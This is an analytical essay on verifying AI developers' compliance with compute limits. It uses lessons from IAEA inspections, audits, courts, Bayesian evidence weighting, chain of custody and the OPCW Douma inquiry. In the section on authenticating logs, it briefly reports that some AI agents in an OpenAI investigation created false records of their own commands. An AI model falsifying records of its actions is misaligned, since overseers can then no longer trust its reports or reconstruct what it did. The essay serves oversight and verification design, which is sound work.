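The IAEA distinguishes between what a state has declared and what it might have left out. For 2024, it concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 75 states. It can reach this conclusion only if it finds no indication that a state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities. For another 61 states that had accepted the Additional Protocol, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. It drew no conclusion about 15 states because their older agreements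 limit its access too much.

AI inspectors could use the same distinction to confirm a developer's declared training runs without claiming that there were no others. They could also say when they don't know. The IAEA (2026) reported in June that it had been unable to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year. This is a serious finding, but not an accusation that Iran has moved the uranium or made a bomb.

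Auditors offer two levels of assurance. To give limited assurance, they mostly question staff and compare figures, then report that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. Ernst & Young has given limited assurance on energy and emissions figures in Google's environmental reports. To give reasonable assurance, auditors test the records in more depth and give an opinion that the accounts are right "in all material respects". Ernst & Young gave such an opinion on the 2018 accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company that admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist.

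An auditor of AI compute should define a material error in FLOP rather than as a percentage. Financial auditors often treat errors below about 5% of profit as immaterial, but an error of 5% in a large developer's chip-hours could hide a training run well above the EU threshold. Readers should check which level of assurance the auditor gave, because a company could publicise a limited review as though it were a full audit.

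Courts require more proof when the consequences are worse. An American civil plaintiff normally has to prove its claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A jury applied this standard in December 2023 when it found that Google had illegally monopolised the market for Android apps. A criminal conviction requires proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2022 a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a Federal Trade Commission investigation by concealing a data breach. A regulator that wanted to jail an AI executive for hiding a training run would need similar proof of what that person knew and did, but to fine the company it might need only to show that the run probably took place.

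### Weighing one flag and then another

Inspectors can use probability to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. Suppose 2% of developers carry out a hidden training run in a given year, and inspectors have a test that flags 90% of hidden runs. The test also flags 5% of developers without a hidden run.

Among 1,000 developers, 20 would have a hidden run, and the test would flag 18 of them. It would also flag 49 of the 980 innocent ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged developers would have a hidden run, so one flag raises the chance from 2% to about 27%:

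(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%

Many people are surprised that a test that catches 90% of hidden runs can be right less than 90% of the time when it flags a developer. This happens because innocent developers greatly outnumber guilty ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them.

If a second, independent test is equally accurate and also flags the developer, the chance rises to about 87%:

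(0.27 × 0.90) ÷ (0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.05) ≈ 87%

A 27% chance is a good reason to ask for more records, but it is well below the civil standard. An 87% chance meets the civil standard, but few people would call it proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because about one in eight accusations made on that basis would be wrong.

The chance that a flagged developer has a hidden run depends as much on how common hidden runs are as on the test's accuracy. If 0.5% of developers had hidden runs, one flag would raise the chance to only 8%. If 10% did, it would raise it to 67%. Nobody knows the true figure for AI developers, so inspectors should show how their conclusion changes under several plausible ones. The test's accuracy is uncertain too. Inspectors can calculate the chance that random reruns will include a false segment of training, but not how often an honest developer's records will look suspicious.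 They could estimate this by trying the test on volunteer companies, some of which had agreed to hide a practice run.

### Why two flags may be worth little more than one

The 87% figure assumes that an innocent developer flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other innocent developer to fail the second. This is often untrue when both tests use the developer's records. For example, the first test might compare job logs with declared chip-hours, and the second might compare them with checkpoints. If a software fault deleted a month of job logs, an innocent developer would probably fail both tests.

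Suppose an innocent developer that fails the first test has a 50% chance of failing the second, instead of 5%. Two flags would then raise the chance of a hidden run to only about 40%:

(0.27 × 0.90) ÷ (0.27 × 0.90 + 0.73 × 0.50) ≈ 40%

Tests that rely on the same records can also make a guilty developer look innocent. If two independent tests each miss 10% of hidden runs, only 1% of hidden runs would escape both. But a developer that had carefully rewritten its job logs might pass every test that relied on them, so a second clean result would add almost no evidence of innocence. Wirecard's auditors reportedly relied for years on documents from the company and a trustee to confirm cash that turned out to be missing, without asking the bank that supposedly held it.

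The IAEA tries to avoid this problem by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news reports, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Krawec (2026), who describes these sources in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. She suggests that independent researchers could soon build a public database of AI companies' announcements, research papers, patents and chip shipments, because they would not need the companies' permission. The database would inevitably be incomplete. A detailed hardware inventory would be more useful, but no international body can yet require one.

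Sources outside the company may not be independent either. A utility's meter readings probably are, but a journalist, a whistleblower and an intelligence agency may all have spoken to the same engineer. Before counting several pieces of evidence separately, inspectors should ask whether one mistake or one dishonest person could explain them all.

### Who has to prove what

Requiring a developer to prove that it had complied would make inspectors' work much easier, but even an honest developer usually can't prove that it never carried out a secret run. Iraq faced roughly this burden after 1991, and it could not document all the weapons it had destroyed. If inspectors instead had to prove every violation without help, a developer could protect itself by keeping no records.

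A sensible rule would require the developer to produce the records that the law demands and the inspectors to prove any violation. Failing to keep the records would then be an offence in itself. A regulator could fine the developer for missing logs without claiming to know what was in them. The EU's AI Act similarly allows fines for refusing access. The fine would have to be large, or a developer that had broken a more important rule might prefer to pay it.

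Oñate's team drew no inference about the Douma attack from Syria's refusal to answer its questions. This cautious rule made the team's conclusion harder to attack, because the conclusion rested entirely on other evidence. But it also means that a guilty government can refuse to answer without the refusal counting against it in the finding.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area, but it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, and it could not investigate freely on Albanian territory. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the court inferred that it must have known about the mines. The court required such inferences to "leave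 no room for reasonable doubt". AI inspectors would be in a similar position if a developer controlled the only copies of its logs. They could reasonably rely on power readings and records of chip deliveries, as long as they had ruled out innocent explanations.

Missing records should count against a developer only to the extent that guilty developers are more likely than innocent ones to lack them. If 60% of guilty developers and 40% of innocent ones were missing their logs from 2023, the absence of those logs would raise a 2% suspicion to only 3%. Deleting the logs in the week after hearing about the inspection would be much stronger evidence. If 30% of guilty developers would do that but only 1% of innocent ones, a 2% suspicion would rise to 38%. These percentages are invented, but the timing would matter with any realistic ones.

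American courts make a similar distinction. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the company that lost them, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the company was careless, the judge can order only what is needed to repair the harm. In the Google case mentioned above, the company had let employees decide whether to keep internal chats that otherwise disappeared after a day. The judge told jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google's case.

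The pattern of missing records can help inspectors tell poor record-keeping from concealment. A developer that has lost about 5% of its job logs at every site probably has an unreliable archive. A developer that has lost 5% at nine sites and 70% at the tenth, for the three months when a former employee says a secret run took place, has much more to explain. Inspectors should also find out whether the people answering their questions were responsible for the records at the time. Syria's new government has had to explain gaps left by officials who hid or destroyed records before it took power, and a developer that buys another AI company might inherit the same problem.

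### Custody and authentication of digital evidence

A chain of custody is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, starting with the person who collected it. Without one, a developer could claim that inspectors had altered a log or mixed it up with another company's.

To copy a server's drive, an inspector would connect it through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read a drive but not change it. She would calculate a fingerprint of the contents and write down the time, the place, the drive's serial number and the names of everyone present. The original would be sealed, and analysts would work only on copies. Each time someone handed over a copy, both people would sign for it, and the recipient would recalculate the fingerprint.

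Evidence from informants rarely comes with such a record, but inspectors can sometimes reconstruct one. Someone picked up a piece of concrete at one of the Douma sites the day after the attack, about two weeks before OPCW inspectors could get there. Oñate's team used it after tracing who had held it until it reached an approved laboratory. Investigators could do the same for a model checkpoint a former employee copied, by interviewing her and examining the drive she used and her employer's access logs.

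A complete chain of custody shows only that a file hasn't changed since the inspectors got it. To authenticate a log, they must also show that it came from the system and period in question. Many job schedulers number jobs in order, so if the log jumps from job 48,200 to job 48,261, inspectors should ask what happened to the 60 in between. They can compare the log with backups, other machines' records of the same jobs, and email alerts sent to the staff on duty. They should also check the clocks, because a server set to the wrong time zone can make a genuine log look forged.

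An authentic log can still be wrong. Some of the AI agents in the OpenAI investigation created false records of their own commands, and those records did come from OpenAI's systems. Inspectors would have needed a second source, such as network traffic, to find out what the agents had done.

### Second teams and dissent

A second team should be able to start from the same sealed evidence and reach the same conclusion. The check is better if the second team doesn't know the first team's conclusion and uses different software and a different company's AI model.

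Something similar happened in the Douma case. An earlier OPCW mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used chlorine as a weapon, but called it only "possible" that the cylinders were the source. Oñate's team brought in a chemist and a toxicologist who had not worked on the case, compared two independent models of how the gas had spread, and concluded that the cylinders were the source. But the team still relied heavily on the first mission's samples, so it could not have corrected a mistake in how inspectors had collected them.

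The OPCW handled internal disagreement less well. In 2019 somebody leaked an engineering assessment by one of its inspectors, who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The published report had not mentioned this view. Critics treated the leak as evidence of a cover-up, and the OPCW responded with an inquiry into the breach of confidentiality. Oñate's team later tested the inspector's explanation with munitions and trajectory specialists, who found that it did not fit the damage to the cylinders. The leak would probably have done less harm if the OPCW had published the inspector's view in 2019, along with its reasons for rejecting it.

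AI inspectors should therefore routinely publish dissenting opinions, removing only genuine secrets. The judges in the Corfu Channel case did so when they split eleven to five on whether Albania was responsible. A developer can use a published dissent in its defence, but inspectors risk losing far more credibility if they hide a serious disagreement and someone reveals it.

### Acceptable uncertainty as a political choice

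Even careful work cannot remove all doubt, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. In August 2026, Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argued in War on the Rocks that this decision is political. Engineers can estimate how likely a system is to detect a hidden run and how often it will raise false alarms, but governments have to decide how much risk to accept.

Daley's main example is the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year, numbers that no seismologist had calculated. American opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain how well it would work and whether a country could dig the cavity unnoticed. Opponents assumed that the concealment would succeed, while supporters emphasised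 how difficult it would be. The same kind of dispute could easily arise over AI, because somebody can always imagine another way to hide a training run.

His second argument is that more assurance exposes more secrets. From a series of compliance reports, a rival could learn how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and where its bottlenecks lie. It could also keep the data and analyse it later with better AI. A government that fears this will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which make the government more afraid of exposure. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

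The two sides can reduce the conflict by agreeing on a threshold and asking a narrow question. For instance, they might decide that inspectors should have a 90% chance of detecting any undeclared run above 10^26 FLOP within three months. Inspectors could then ask for chip counts and monthly electricity readings without seeing any code. Anyone who objected that a cheat could split the run among 20 sites would have to show that this lowered the chance of detection below 90%, not just that it was conceivable. The IAEA already uses goals of this kind for nuclear inspections. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within about a month and isn't expected to detect every smaller loss.

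Daley accepts much of this. He wants states to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance, and to give inspectors only narrowly specified records. He also wants independent teams to test possible evasions under agreed assumptions, then publish the uncertainty even when the methods must stay secret. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. Scientists spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty, which is far too long for AI.

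A threshold also has to change as training becomes more efficient, and each revision would give opponents another chance to demand more. Narrow questions help even less when inspectors need to find out how a model came to behave dangerously, because they can't know in advance which records will matter. But Daley's problem seems manageable when inspectors only need to decide whether a developer exceeded a compute limit, particularly if the parties agree on the standard of proof before they suspect anyone.
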